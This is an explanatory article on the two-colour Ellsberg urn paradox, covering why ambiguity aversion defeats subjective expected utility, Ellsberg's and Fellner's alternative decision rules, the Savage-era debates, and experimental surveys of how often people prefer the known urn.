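# The two-colour Ellsberg urns: why people prefer the known urn, and which decision models can explain it

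## The two urns, the four bets and why no single probability fits the usual choices

The two-colour Ellsberg urns are a thought experiment from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). They belong to decision theory, the study of how people choose, and should choose, under uncertainty. A person compares simple bets on the colour of a ball, and an observer tries to infer from her answers how likely she thinks each colour is. The observer can't do this for many people, because they prefer to bet on an urn whose mix of colours they know over one whose mix they don't know, whichever colour the bet is on, and no ordinary assignment of probabilities to the colours fits those preferences.

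The failure matters because economists had built their main theory of choice on the idea that such probabilities always exist. The view that any uncertainty can and should be expressed as probabilities has dominated economic theory since the mid-twentieth century, according to *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011). Ellsberg's two problems, this one and a version with three colours in a single urn, are still the main motivation for research on the alternatives, according to *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013).

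### The urns and the bets

The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the person can check this. The unknown urn also holds 100 balls, all red or black, but she learns nothing about the mix, so the number of red balls could be anything from 0 to 100. A bet names an urn and a colour. Someone draws one ball at random from that urn, and the bet pays 100 dollars if the ball has the named colour and nothing otherwise.

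| Bet | Contents of the urn | Pays 100 dollars on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known red | 50 red, 50 black | red | 1/2 |
| Known black | 50 red, 50 black | black | 1/2 |
| Unknown red | 100 balls, mix undisclosed | red | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Unknown black | 100 balls, mix undisclosed | black | anything from 0 to 1 |

Ellsberg asks two pairs of questions. In the first pair, the person says whether she would rather bet on red or black, first for the unknown urn and then for the known one. In the second pair, the colour is fixed and she says which urn she would rather bet on, first for red and then for black. She can always answer that she is indifferent, and she never chooses a colour and an urn at the same time.

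The typical person does not care which colour she bets on in either urn, a property called colour symmetry. For each colour, she strictly prefers the bet on the known urn. This pair of preferences is the standard pattern, and economists call it ambiguity aversion. Other people are indifferent between the urns (ambiguity neutrality), and a small minority prefer the unknown urn for both colours (ambiguity seeking). The size of each group depends on the experiment.

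### Risk, ambiguity and expected utility

A person who bets on the known urn faces risk, meaning that she knows the chances but not which ball will come out. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from situations where nobody has supplied the probabilities or can calculate them, and the unknown urn is one of these situations. Economists now mostly use Ellsberg's word, ambiguity, for uncertainty about an event when nobody has stated its probability and the available information does not settle it, though Machina and Siniscalchi warn that not everyone agrees on an exact definition. Ambiguity is common outside the laboratory. Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five online calculators and gets answers between 25 and 53 per cent.

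Utility is a number that measures how much a person values an outcome. If u(x) is her utility from receiving x dollars, and a bet pays 100 dollars with probability p, the expected utility of the bet is

p × u(100) + (1 − p) × u(0).

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the money she receives. The known bet gives her an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is also her utility from a sure 25 dollars. So 25 dollars is her certainty equivalent for the bet, the sure amount she finds exactly as good. It is below the average payout of 50 dollars because she is averse to risk.

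The formula requires a probability p, but none is given for the unknown urn. Subjective expected utility uses the person's own degree of belief instead. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard form in 1954. He set out conditions on a person's choices and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as though she had one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome, and picked the option with the highest expected utility. An observer can infer these probabilities from her choices alone. If she would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another, she must think the first event more likely.

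Two of Savage's conditions matter most for the urns. The first is that a person must rank her options consistently, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer A to C. The second, which Savage called the sure-thing principle, is that if two bets pay the same amount in some event, her choice between them should not depend on that amount.

### The contradiction

Suppose a person with the standard pattern is maximising subjective expected utility. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so let u(100) = 1 and u(0) = 0. The value of each bet is then simply the probability that it wins, and each known bet is worth ½. Since she prefers known red to unknown red,

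p(unknown red) < ½.

Since she prefers known black to unknown black,

p(unknown black) < ½.

But every ball in the unknown urn is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are below one half. People with the reverse preference would need both probabilities to be above one half, which is also impossible.

Both comparisons are needed to reach this conclusion. Someone who suspects that the unknown urn holds mostly black balls, and puts the probability of red at 0.4, for example, has a good reason to prefer known red to unknown red. She should then also prefer unknown black, at 0.6, to known black. An experimenter who asked only about red could not tell her apart from someone with the standard pattern.

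Certainty equivalents can be used to calculate how far the probabilities for the unknown urn fall short of 1. Suppose the person with square-root utility values each known bet at 25 dollars and each unknown bet at 16. The difference of 9 dollars is her ambiguity premium. A value of 16 dollars corresponds to a utility of 4, and hence to a winning probability of 0.4. This applies to both red and black, so her probabilities sum to 0.8. A more or less curved utility function would change this sum, but the sum would still be below 1. All four bets have the same two prizes, so risk aversion lowers the value of known and unknown bets equally and cannot explain the difference between them.

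Ellsberg also derived the conflict directly from Savage's conditions, without using probabilities. In a slightly shortened version of his argument, every ball is marked with the urn it came from, and both urns are poured into one, which then holds 200 balls. By the sure-thing principle, someone who prefers a bet on known red to a bet on unknown red should keep that preference if both bets also pay the same amount on known black. She should therefore prefer "known red or known black" to "unknown red or known black". The first of these bets wins on any ball from the known urn, which is exactly half of the 200, so she should find it just as good as a bet on the other half, "unknown red or unknown black". It follows that she should prefer "unknown red or unknown black" to "unknown red or known black". Both bets pay on unknown red, so by the sure-thing principle she should keep this preference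 when that payment is removed, and prefer unknown black to known black. In the standard pattern, people prefer known black. Someone who shows this pattern and is indifferent between the two halves of the big urn violates the sure-thing principle or the requirement of a consistent ranking.

### What colour symmetry adds

If a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn, subjective expected utility implies that she considers the two colours equally probable, so each has probability ½. The unknown bets are then worth exactly as much to her as the known ones, and her ambiguity premium is zero. A single strict preference for either urn, on either colour, therefore contradicts the theory.

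It does not matter how she arrives at one half. She might think that every mix from 0 to 100 red balls is equally likely, or that a separate coin toss decided the colour of each ball. John Maynard Keynes used an urn just like this one in 1921 to criticise the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle does not determine which of the two beliefs to hold. As Machina and Siniscalchi point out, the beliefs are equivalent for a bet on one draw and differ only for bets on several draws. Both give an average of 50 red balls, as does the belief that all 100 balls have the same colour, with even odds on which. Averaging is itself an assumption, however, and some of the models that economists have since proposed do without it.

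Ellsberg noted that indifference between two complementary bets shows equal probabilities only if the person has probabilities in mind at all. Someone who cared only about the worst possible outcome would also be indifferent between red and black, because either bet may pay nothing. A model can therefore treat the two colours alike without giving each a probability of one half, and many later explanations of the standard pattern rely on this.

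### Keeping the probabilities and changing the formula

One obvious explanation is that people do assign a probability to each colour, but the expected utility formula might be wrong. There were already reasons to doubt the formula. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais had published examples in which people's choices break the rules of expected utility even though they know every probability involved. The urn choices may be another violation of the same kind.

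They are not, and the reason is quite general. Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, showed how to derive a person's probabilities from her choices without assuming that she maximises expected utility, and without implying it either. The result is a much larger class of people, whom economists call probabilistically sophisticated. Such a person works in two steps. She gives every event one probability, which turns each bet into a lottery with definite chances. She then ranks the lotteries by any function V she likes, which may or may not be expected utility, and from this point on the events themselves make no difference to her. If μ is her probability for an event, her value for a bet on it is

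V(100 dollars with probability μ; nothing with probability 1 − μ).

The argument assumes only that she prefers a larger chance of the prize to a smaller one. Given colour symmetry, μ must then be ½ for both unknown red and unknown black. After the first step, unknown red and known red are therefore the same lottery, 100 dollars or nothing at even odds, so V gives them the same value whatever its form. Without colour symmetry, a preference for both known bets would still require two values of μ that are each below ½ but sum to one, which is impossible. Machina and Siniscalchi conclude that a probabilistically sophisticated person can make Allais's choices but not Ellsberg's.

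Rank-dependent utility, a popular model of choice under known risk, makes this concrete. In it a person does not use probabilities as they stand. She passes them through a weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1 but need not be a straight line. For a bet with one prize the formula, which Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023) set out in *Source Theory*, comes down to

w(p) × u(100) + (1 − w(p)) × u(0).

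Say that w(½) = 0.42, so that our person with square-root utility treats an even chance as somewhat worse than even. Her certainty equivalent for the known bet drops from 25 dollars to about 17.60. Unknown red also has probability ½ for her, so it gets the same weight and is also worth about 17.60. The ambiguity premium is still zero. Her weighting function explains why she would pay little for an even chance of 100 dollars, but it doesn't explain why people prefer the known urn, because it lowers the value of both bets equally.

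Baillon and colleagues avoid the negative result by letting the person have a different weighting function for each urn. If an even chance gets the weight 0.5 in the known urn and 0.4 in the unknown one, she values the bets at 25 and 16 dollars while still regarding red and black as equally likely in both. The negative result therefore rules out only a probability for unknown red that she uses *in the same way* as the known probability of one half. In Baillon and colleagues' model she remains probabilistically sophisticated within each urn but not across the two, because equal probabilities can get different weights in different urns. Whether people actually weight probabilities according to the source of the uncertainty is an empirical question that the two urns alone cannot settle.

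### A test for models

A model that is to explain the usual answers to all of Ellsberg's questions must therefore allow

value of unknown red = value of unknown black < value of known red = value of known black.

The equality on the left and the inequality are separate conditions. A person who believes that the unknown urn is 40 per cent red values unknown red below the known bet and unknown black above it. A person who considers only the worst outcome values both colours equally, but also values both urns equally, because all four bets can pay nothing. Subjective expected utility allows either colour symmetry or a preference for the known urn on one colour, but not both. The same is true of rank-dependent utility with a single weighting function.

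Several models can explain the usual choices in the original four bets, for quite different reasons, so experimenters have had to change the urns to tell the models apart.

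## Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment and the rule he proposed

John Maynard Keynes compared a known urn with an unknown one forty years before Ellsberg, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), to illustrate what he called the weight of an argument. For Keynes, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between the evidence for and against it, while the weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. In his example, one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers. In the other, the proportion is unknown, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that probability has more weight when the urn is known.

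Keynes was unsure whether this should affect anyone's choices. In his chapter on weight he doubted that the idea had much practical significance. Later in the book he asked whether, of two equal probabilities, we should prefer to act on the one with more knowledge behind it. He called the question "highly perplexing" but leaned towards yes. He even wrote down a formula that would produce this preference. If p is the probability of winning a prize, q the probability of not winning it, and w the weight on a scale from 0 to 1, the prize is multiplied by

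2pw / ((1 + q)(1 + w)).

A known bet with p = ½ and full weight gets the coefficient 1/3. If the weight for the unknown urn is ½, a bet on either colour from that urn gets 2/9. Someone who followed the formula would therefore show the standard pattern. But Keynes offered the formula only as an illustration, and doubted that any such formula would settle the matter.

Frank Knight, also writing in 1921, imagined one man who knows the proportions in an urn and another who knows only that it holds red and black balls. He thought the second man would have to bet as though the chances were equal. Ellsberg came across this passage long after he had begun his own work, and thought his results directly contradicted it.

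The closest forerunner of Ellsberg's urns was an experiment with matches. In July 1957 the economist John Chipman, who had supervised Ellsberg's undergraduate thesis at Harvard, offered people boxes of match heads and match stems. Some boxes had a stated mix of 60 to 40, 50 to 50 or 40 to 60. For the others, people saw only a sample of ten matches. They then chose which box to draw from, and a match head paid 25 cents. One choice was between a box with 50 heads and 50 stems and an unknown box whose sample had five of each. Ellsberg calls this experiment "almost identical" to his own and says its results favour his hypotheses.

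Ellsberg had devised his urns by February 1958, when he was a research fellow at Harvard. In 1959 he joined the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked on military problems. He presented the urns at seminars there and at several universities before publishing them in November 1961.

### Asking people who knew the theory

Ellsberg described the bets to colleagues and seminar audiences, asked what they would choose, and let them reconsider once they saw the conflict with Savage's axioms. He did not pay anyone or draw any balls. He joked that people in a real experiment would probably have "a profound color preference" and other biases.

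Ellsberg had a more serious reason for asking hypothetical questions. Savage offered his axioms as rules that a reasonable person would want to follow, so a hasty choice that broke them did not count against them. Savage had broken them in 1952 on one of Allais's examples, but he changed his answer after thinking it over and later wrote that he had corrected an error. The historian of economics Carlo Zappia writes in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (2015) that Ellsberg accepted this defence in principle. He therefore looked for people who understood the axioms, saw that their choices broke them, and kept their choices anyway.

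Ellsberg reported that the economist Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey of RAND broke the axioms "cheerfully, even with gusto". Others did so reluctantly but would not change their minds. Savage, too, kept choices that broke the axioms when Ellsberg last tested him, and Ellsberg admitted that he had been reluctant to try him again. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson and the statistician Robert Schlaifer did not break the axioms, or said that they would not. People in this group tended to trust the axioms over their intuition and, when in doubt, to treat the colours as equally likely. Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, made intuitive choices that broke the axioms, but he felt guilty about them and went back to further analysis.

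Ellsberg names respondents but gives no counts, and most of the people he asked were academics. His evidence is therefore a poor guide to how common the standard pattern is. But a few experts who keep their choices after reflection are enough to cast doubt on Savage's claim about reasonable people.

Some critics might have blamed the answers on the complete lack of information about the unknown urn, so Ellsberg also asked people to suppose they had already drawn two balls from it, one red and one black, or four balls, two of each colour. They were then willing to pay somewhat more for a bet on the unknown urn, but still much less than for a bet on the known one.

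### Which axiom fails

The standard pattern does not show whether the person has stopped ranking her options consistently, given up the sure-thing principle, or both. Ellsberg reports an example by the economist Kenneth Arrow that makes this clear. It uses the combined urn of the previous section, which holds 100 balls from the unknown urn plus 50 known red and 50 known black balls. The person considers four bets.

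| Bet | Unknown red | Unknown black | Known red | Known black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unknown ball | wins | wins | loses | loses |
| Any red ball | wins | loses | wins | loses |
| Any black ball | loses | wins | loses | wins |
| Any known ball | loses | loses | wins | wins |

Suppose she is indifferent between "any unknown ball" and "any known ball", because each wins on exactly half of the 200 balls. Suppose she is also indifferent between "any red ball" and "any black ball", each of which wins on between 50 and 150 balls. And suppose she prefers "any unknown ball" to "any red ball", because she likes to know her chances. How should she choose between "any known ball" and "any black ball"?

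She is indifferent between "any known ball" and "any unknown ball", prefers "any unknown ball" to "any red ball", and is indifferent between "any red ball" and "any black ball". If her ranking is consistent, she should therefore take "any known ball" over "any red ball" or "any black ball".

The sure-thing principle leads to the opposite answer. "Any unknown ball" and "any red ball" both win on unknown red and both lose on known black, so her preference for the first must mean that she would rather win on unknown black than on known red. "Any black ball" and "any known ball" differ in the same way, since both lose on unknown red and both win on known black. She should therefore take "any black ball".

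Whichever bet she prefers, she breaks one of the two conditions, and if she is indifferent she breaks both. Someone who simply likes to know her chances will probably choose "any known ball" and give up the sure-thing principle, though the original choices between the two urns don't establish this.

Ellsberg's three-colour urn is a cleaner test of the sure-thing principle. It holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People choose first between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Very often they choose red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. A yellow ball loses both bets in the first choice and wins both in the second, so under the sure-thing principle it should not affect either choice. Someone who chooses red over black should therefore also choose "red or yellow".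 This argument doesn't assume that she is indifferent between any of the bets or rely on a chain of preferences, so the choices conflict with the sure-thing principle alone.

### Rules that look only at the payoffs

Theorists in the 1950s had several rules for choosing without probabilities, but Ellsberg showed that none of the familiar ones explains the choices. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0.

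Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed, is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst payoff. It leaves the person indifferent between all four bets, since each of them can lose. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had proposed a less gloomy rule, which scores each option by

α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff,

where α measures the person's optimism. Every bet can also win, so every bet scores α, and a person of any degree of optimism is indifferent again.

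Savage's rule of minimax regret compares each payoff with the best the bettor could have had from the same draws. Suppose she is choosing between a bet on red from the known urn and a bet on red from the unknown urn, and a ball is drawn from each. If the known urn gives black and the unknown urn gives red, her regret from choosing the known urn is 1. If the colours come out the other way round, she has the same regret from choosing the unknown urn. The largest possible regret is 1 for both bets, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer either.

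All three rules fail because they use no information about the mix of colours. They would also leave her indifferent between betting on red from an urn with 99 red balls and from an urn with one. They were meant for a person who knows nothing about the chances, but people who face the two urns know a good deal about one of them.

### The best estimate and the worst case

People who broke the axioms told Ellsberg that they were responding to the quality of their information about the chances, which he called ambiguity. Ambiguity depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is, and whether the sources agree, so it can be high even when information is plentiful. Zappia recounts an example from Ellsberg's 1962 doctoral thesis in which a panel of intelligence experts advises the President on Soviet weapons. Each expert gives a precise set of probabilities, but no two sets are the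 same.

His rule starts from all the probability distributions that a person cannot confidently rule out, which economists now call her set of priors. One of these distributions is her best estimate. For each option, she works out the expected utility under the best estimate and the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. She then chooses the option with the highest score, where the score is

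ρ × estimated value + (1 − ρ) × worst value.

The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is her confidence in the estimate. Ellsberg took the idea from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who had published a similar rule in 1952.

The worst value in this formula is the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, not the worst payoff, as in maximin. A bet on the known urn can lose, but its expected utility is ½ under every distribution in the set, so its worst value is ½. For a bet on red from the unknown urn, the worst case is an urn with no red balls. If her best estimate for the unknown urn is an even mix and ρ is 3/4, the scores are as follows.

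| Bet | Estimated value | Worst value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Known black | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Unknown red | 1/2 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Unknown black | 1/2 | 0 | 0.375 |

This is the standard pattern, with her indifferent between the two colours in each urn. The unknown urn cannot be both all black and all red, but she considers each bet separately, and a different worst case lowers the value of each. If her utility is the square root of the money, as in the previous section's example, she values an unknown bet at about 14 dollars and a known bet at 25, so her ambiguity premium is about 11 dollars.

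The same rule produces the usual choices for the three-colour urn. If she estimates that black and yellow are equally common, and ρ is again 3/4, red scores 0.33 and black 0.25, while "red or yellow" scores 0.58 and "black or yellow" 0.67.

The rule also fits two other observations of Ellsberg's. First, when a sample makes the person in the table more confident, ρ rises and the unknown bets gain value, but they stay below the known ones until ρ reaches 1. Second, many people still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it held only 49 red balls and 51 black ones. This conflicts with the suggestion by Chipman and the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen that people consider the quality of their information only to choose between equal chances. Under Ellsberg's rule, people trade off the quality of their information against the chance of winning. The person in the table would still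 bet on red from the known urn if it had 38 red balls, but would switch to the unknown urn at 37.

An observer cannot tell how confident she is from her choices between the urns alone. Suppose she is sure that the unknown urn holds at least 20 balls of each colour. The worst value is then 0.2, and with confidence ρ = 3/4 each unknown bet scores 0.425. Someone who rules out no mix but has confidence ρ = 0.85 gives each bet the same score.

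Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that the person counts the worst possibilities twice, since her best estimate already includes them with whatever probability she thinks they deserve. She replies that she knows her estimate rests on little evidence. She would act on it if the stakes were pennies, but if they are important she also wants to know how much she might reasonably expect to lose. Ellsberg describes such people as conservative rather than pessimistic, because they don't actually expect the worst but act as though it were somewhat more likely than they estimate. He added that the rule never produces circular preferences or leads them to choose an option that is worse whatever happens. In practice, it favours familiar ways of doing things, whose risks people think they know, over innovations. He did not consider his defence of the rule conclusive, and said that discussions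 with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised questions in his mind about it.

### Fellner's slanted probabilities

William Fellner, an economist at Yale, found the same preference with playing cards and reported it in the same issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* as Ellsberg's article. His subjects could bet on a colour of their choice from either a deck of guaranteed composition or one whose composition they did not know. Most chose the guaranteed deck. Fellner suggested that people have probabilities in mind but "slant" them when they are uncertain. For example, someone who thinks red and black each have an even chance in the unknown deck might bet as though each chance were 0.375.

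Fellner's correction gives the same answers as Ellsberg's rule for the four original bets, but by different reasoning. Fellner's person has one slanted probability for each colour, and the two add up to less than 1. In Ellsberg's rule the weights always add up to 1, but they depend on the bet. The person in the table acts as though red had a chance of 0.375 and black 0.625 when she considers unknown red, and she swaps the two figures when she considers unknown black. Ellsberg thought that Fellner's evidence supported his own findings, but he doubted that a correction that ignores which outcomes pay could explain all the behaviour he had seen. Fellner had also not encouraged his subjects to reflect on their choices, so his experiment could not show whether they would stand by them.

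### People who prefer the unknown urn

Ellsberg's 1961 rule cannot describe the minority who prefer the unknown urn for both colours. A bet's worst value is never higher than its estimated value, so a bet on the unknown urn with an estimated value of ½ scores at most ½. It scores exactly ½, the same as a bet on the known urn, only if the person is fully confident in her estimate or sees no worse case. Under the rule, she can therefore be indifferent between the urns but can never prefer the unknown one.

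Ellsberg knew this. He pointed out in the article that some people might ask about the best value they could reasonably expect, and that this would lead them to choose the unknown urn. An earlier version of his paper, which he had presented in December 1960, had scored each option by a mixture of its best and worst values, much as Hurwicz had proposed in 1951. In the thesis he combined this formula with the one from the article, so that the score became

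ρ × estimated value + (1 − ρ) × [α × best value + (1 − α) × worst value].

The new number α, again between 0 and 1, measures optimism. The best value of an unknown bet is 1, since all the balls might be of the winning colour. With an estimate of ½ and a worst value of 0, either unknown bet then scores

½ + (1 − ρ)(α − ½).

If ρ is 3/4 and α is 0, the score is 0.375, as in the article. If α is 0.8, the score is 0.575, and the person prefers the unknown urn for both colours. If α is exactly ½, she is indifferent between the urns however little she trusts her estimate. Indifference can therefore mean either that she is confident in her estimate or that she gives the best and worst cases equal weight.

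The thesis rule can describe all three kinds of answer that Ellsberg had heard, but it needs a second number that nobody can observe directly. Zappia notes that the theory does not specify how to set either number for a particular person in a particular situation, and compares this to expected utility, which does not determine the shape of anyone's utility function. Ellsberg warned against treating the two numbers as a way of achieving "pseudo-generality".

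Another reason he included the optimists was that he considered them no less reasonable than the majority. In 2011 he wrote that he had never regarded the phenomenon he was studying as ambiguity aversion, because some people deliberately and consistently chose the more ambiguous option. He had written in the thesis that any rule he would accept for his own decisions in highly uncertain situations would have to consider favourable possibilities as well as the worst ones.

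### Mistakes or considered choices

The statistician Harry Roberts replied to Ellsberg in 1963. He argued that people who break Savage's axioms have made a mistake or misunderstood the question, and would stop once someone explained this to them. Raiffa had argued similarly in 1961 that people could remove the disadvantage of the unknown urn by tossing a coin to choose the colour. Ellsberg answered that Roberts had overlooked the people the article was about, who had understood the axioms, seen the conflict and decided to keep their choices. This is a good answer to the claim that all such choices are mistakes, but it doesn't show how many ordinary people would keep theirs after the same explanation. Raiffa's own discomfort suggests that some would not.

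A stronger charge of irrationality would be that these people can be led into a guaranteed loss. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had argued that this can happen to anyone whose betting prices do not follow the rules of probability. In the thesis, Ellsberg drew on work by the statistician Cedric Smith to reply that de Finetti's argument also assumes that a person will sell a bet for the price at which she would buy it.

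Suppose her utility equals the money she receives and she follows the 1961 rule with ρ = 3/4. She will pay at most 37.50 dollars for a 100-dollar bet on either colour from the unknown urn. If she sells one of these bets, her estimated loss is 50 dollars and her worst possible loss is 100, so she asks for at least 62.50. At these prices she avoids a certain loss, because she pays 75 dollars and receives 100 if she buys both bets, and receives 125 and pays out 100 if she sells both. If she had to sell at her buying price, an opponent could buy both bets for 75 dollars and collect 100 whichever colour was drawn.

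Savage never published a systematic reply. Ellsberg sent him the thesis in May 1962, with a note describing it as "a 400-page letter to you, designed to change your mind", but Zappia found no evidence that Savage ever wrote the comments he had promised on an earlier draft. In letters to de Finetti and Fellner, Savage allowed that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's point and that his own assumptions might be unsatisfactory, but he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. From this correspondence, Zappia concludes that Savage would have carefully considered a more realistic set of axioms if his critics had produced one. Zappia (2020), in *Paradox?*, found a similar attitude in an exchange between Savage and the philosopher Karl Popper early in 1958, just after Ellsberg had tested Savage. Popper's argument did not convince Savage, but he was not hostile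 to a more general theory as long as it rested on axioms. Ellsberg had no axioms for his rule, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler did not publish a set for a related rule, in which only the worst value counts, until 1989.

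## Replications: how many people prefer the known urn

Ellsberg described how his colleagues chose between the urns but did not count their answers. *What Price Ambiguity?* (Becker and Brownson, 1964) provides one of the earliest counts and also measures how much money people would give up to bet on the known urn instead of the unknown one. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) puts the share of ambiguity-averse subjects in that experiment at 47 per cent. It lists the experiment among five studies in its survey that offered no monetary incentives, so the subjects, like Ellsberg's, lost no money if they answered carelessly.

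### What the surveys found

Oechssler and Roomets collected every experiment they could find that used one of Ellsberg's urns and reported enough data to calculate the share of ambiguity-averse subjects, 40 in total. The average share is 56.6 per cent and the median 58.5, but results range from 8 per cent in one version of a three-colour experiment to 93 per cent in a two-colour one. Leaving out the five highest and five lowest results barely changes the average. The average also differs little by number of colours, at about 57 per cent for the 29 two-colour experiments and about 55 for the 11 three-colour ones.

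Whether an experiment could distinguish a strict preference for the known urn from indifference matters more. Half of the experiments could, for example because subjects stated prices or the unknown bet carried a slightly larger prize. In these, the average share of subjects preferring the known urn is 51.2 per cent, against about 62 per cent in the others. Among the two-colour experiments alone, the figures are about 53 and 61 per cent. Indifference probably explains some of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

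Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen surveyed the experiments to see how strongly people prefer the known urn. *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2018) reports that the average ambiguity premium in that survey, the amount by which people value the unknown bet below the known one, is roughly 14 per cent of the known bet's average payout. The average risk premium, the amount by which people value the known bet below its average payout, is about 17 per cent. With a 100-dollar prize, the known bet pays 50 dollars on average. Someone with both premiums would value it at 41.50 dollars and the unknown bet at 34.50.

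Cubitt and colleagues found a similar balance when their subjects had some information about the unknown mix. They filled a bag with either seven orange balls and three blue, or three orange and seven blue, depending on the number on a hidden ball, and gave different subjects different clues about that number. They estimated what each subject believed and how much she disliked the remaining ambiguity. On average, the ambiguity premium was about as large as the risk premium, though subjects differed widely in both their beliefs and their premiums.

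### How the question changes the count

The simplest test is a single choice between a bet on red from the known urn and a bet on red from the unknown urn, so it cannot detect indifference. Suppose 100 people don't care which urn they bet on. If each chooses by tossing a coin, about 50 will appear ambiguity averse. If they all use the known mix as a tie-breaker, which Oechssler and Roomets consider quite forgivable, all 100 will appear ambiguity averse.

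Asking about both colours identifies people who merely suspect that the unknown urn is short of one colour. It also identifies some of the indifferent people who choose at random. If the 100 indifferent people choose at random, about 25 will choose the known urn twice, 25 the unknown urn twice, and 50 each urn once. But people who use the known mix as a tie-breaker will still choose the known urn both times.

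Oechssler and Roomets removed the tie in their experiment. They used an urn of 30 marbles, some green and the rest yellow or blue in an unknown mix. One treatment had 9 green marbles, which left 21 for the other two colours. A person who thinks yellow and blue equally likely expects 10.5 of each, so if she bets on green, she is accepting a lower chance of winning to avoid the ambiguity. Another treatment had 11 green marbles, so only a person who likes ambiguity would bet on yellow or blue. The subjects were economics students in Heidelberg and Mannheim, and the prize was 6 euros. About 40 per cent made an ambiguity-averse choice and about 25 per cent an ambiguity-seeking one.

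Each student made only one decision. When an experimenter pays for one of several decisions drawn at random, a subject can combine her choices so that the ambiguity cancels out, and *Randomize at your own Risk* suggests that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects treat their choices as a single problem. But a student who bet on green rather than yellow may just have believed that there were few yellow marbles, and one decision isn't enough to tell.

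A price list measures how strong the preference is. The subject makes a series of choices between a bet on one urn and a sure sum that rises from one choice to the next. The sum at which she switches to the sure payment gives her certainty equivalent for the bet. The experimenter repeats this for the other urn, and the difference between the two certainty equivalents is the ambiguity premium. Errors in both measurements therefore affect the premium. An ambiguity-neutral person who switches one line too early in only one list will appear ambiguity averse or ambiguity seeking, depending on the list.

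Experimenters can instead keep the prize fixed and vary the chance of winning from the known urn until the subject is indifferent between the two bets. The chance at that point is her matching probability. The person with square-root utility from the first section, who values the unknown bet at 16 dollars, has a matching probability of 0.4, because a known 40 per cent chance of 100 dollars is also worth 16 dollars to her. Someone whose utility equals the money she receives can have the same matching probability, but her ambiguity premium would be 10 dollars rather than 9. Both bets pay the same prize, so matching probabilities do not depend on how a person values money.

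In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tried two of these methods on the same people. In the part of their experiment closest to Ellsberg's, 72 subjects could win 20 euros by drawing the right colour from a bag of 100 chips in two colours. Each subject had picked the winning colour for the unknown bag before learning anything about the task. When subjects made a single choice between the bags, 61 per cent took the known one and 39 per cent the unknown one.

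The same subjects then worked through a list of nine choices in which the number of winning chips in the known bag rose from 25 to 65 in steps of five. A neutral person is indifferent when the known bag holds 50 winning chips, so she should switch to it at 50 or 55. Of the 70 subjects with usable lists, 63 per cent did this. The other 26 were clearly not neutral, but some of them liked ambiguity. The median matching probability was 0.48. Someone who slightly dislikes the unknown bag could also switch at 50, so some of the people who appeared neutral may not have been. Still, most of those who took the known bag in the single choice would not have given up many winning chips for it.

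The subjects were not perfectly consistent either. When the list repeated the original choice between the two bags, 73 per cent gave the same answer as before, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had tossed a coin each time.

### The American public and students in 30 countries

Most of these experiments used students. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, tested 3,258 members of the American Life Panel, a representative group of US residents who regularly answer internet surveys. Respondents chose between a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls and a box whose mix was hidden, or clicked "Indifferent". They could win 15 dollars if a purple ball was drawn from the box they chose. If they chose a box, the researchers changed the number of purple balls in the known box and repeated the question,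 for up to four rounds, to approximate their matching probability. The researchers played one of each person's choices for real money, and 1,590 people won the prize.

Of these respondents, 52 per cent were ambiguity averse, 38 per cent ambiguity seeking and 10 per cent neutral. The averse share is close to the survey average for experiments that test for strict preference, but the seeking share is much larger than the small minority theorists usually have in mind. The winning colour was purple for everyone, so some respondents may have been guessing at the mix instead of reacting to ambiguity. However, letting people change the colour in a separate check made no significant difference.

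The share of people counted as neutral was 10 per cent in the panel and 63 per cent in Kocher and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies defined neutrality differently. Dimmock and colleagues counted a person as neutral if she treated the unknown box exactly like an even chance, while Kocher and colleagues included everyone who switched within a small range. The strength of the preference was similar in both studies. Dimmock and colleagues describe the average respondent as only slightly ambiguity averse, and their fitted model implies a matching probability of about 0.48 for an even chance, the same as Kocher and colleagues' median.

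Men and people with a college degree were more ambiguity averse than other respondents. Dimmock and colleagues take the education result as evidence that poor cognitive skills are not the only source of ambiguity aversion. The result also fits badly with Harry Roberts's view that people who break Savage's axioms have misunderstood the question, though the survey didn't test that view directly because it didn't explain the axioms.

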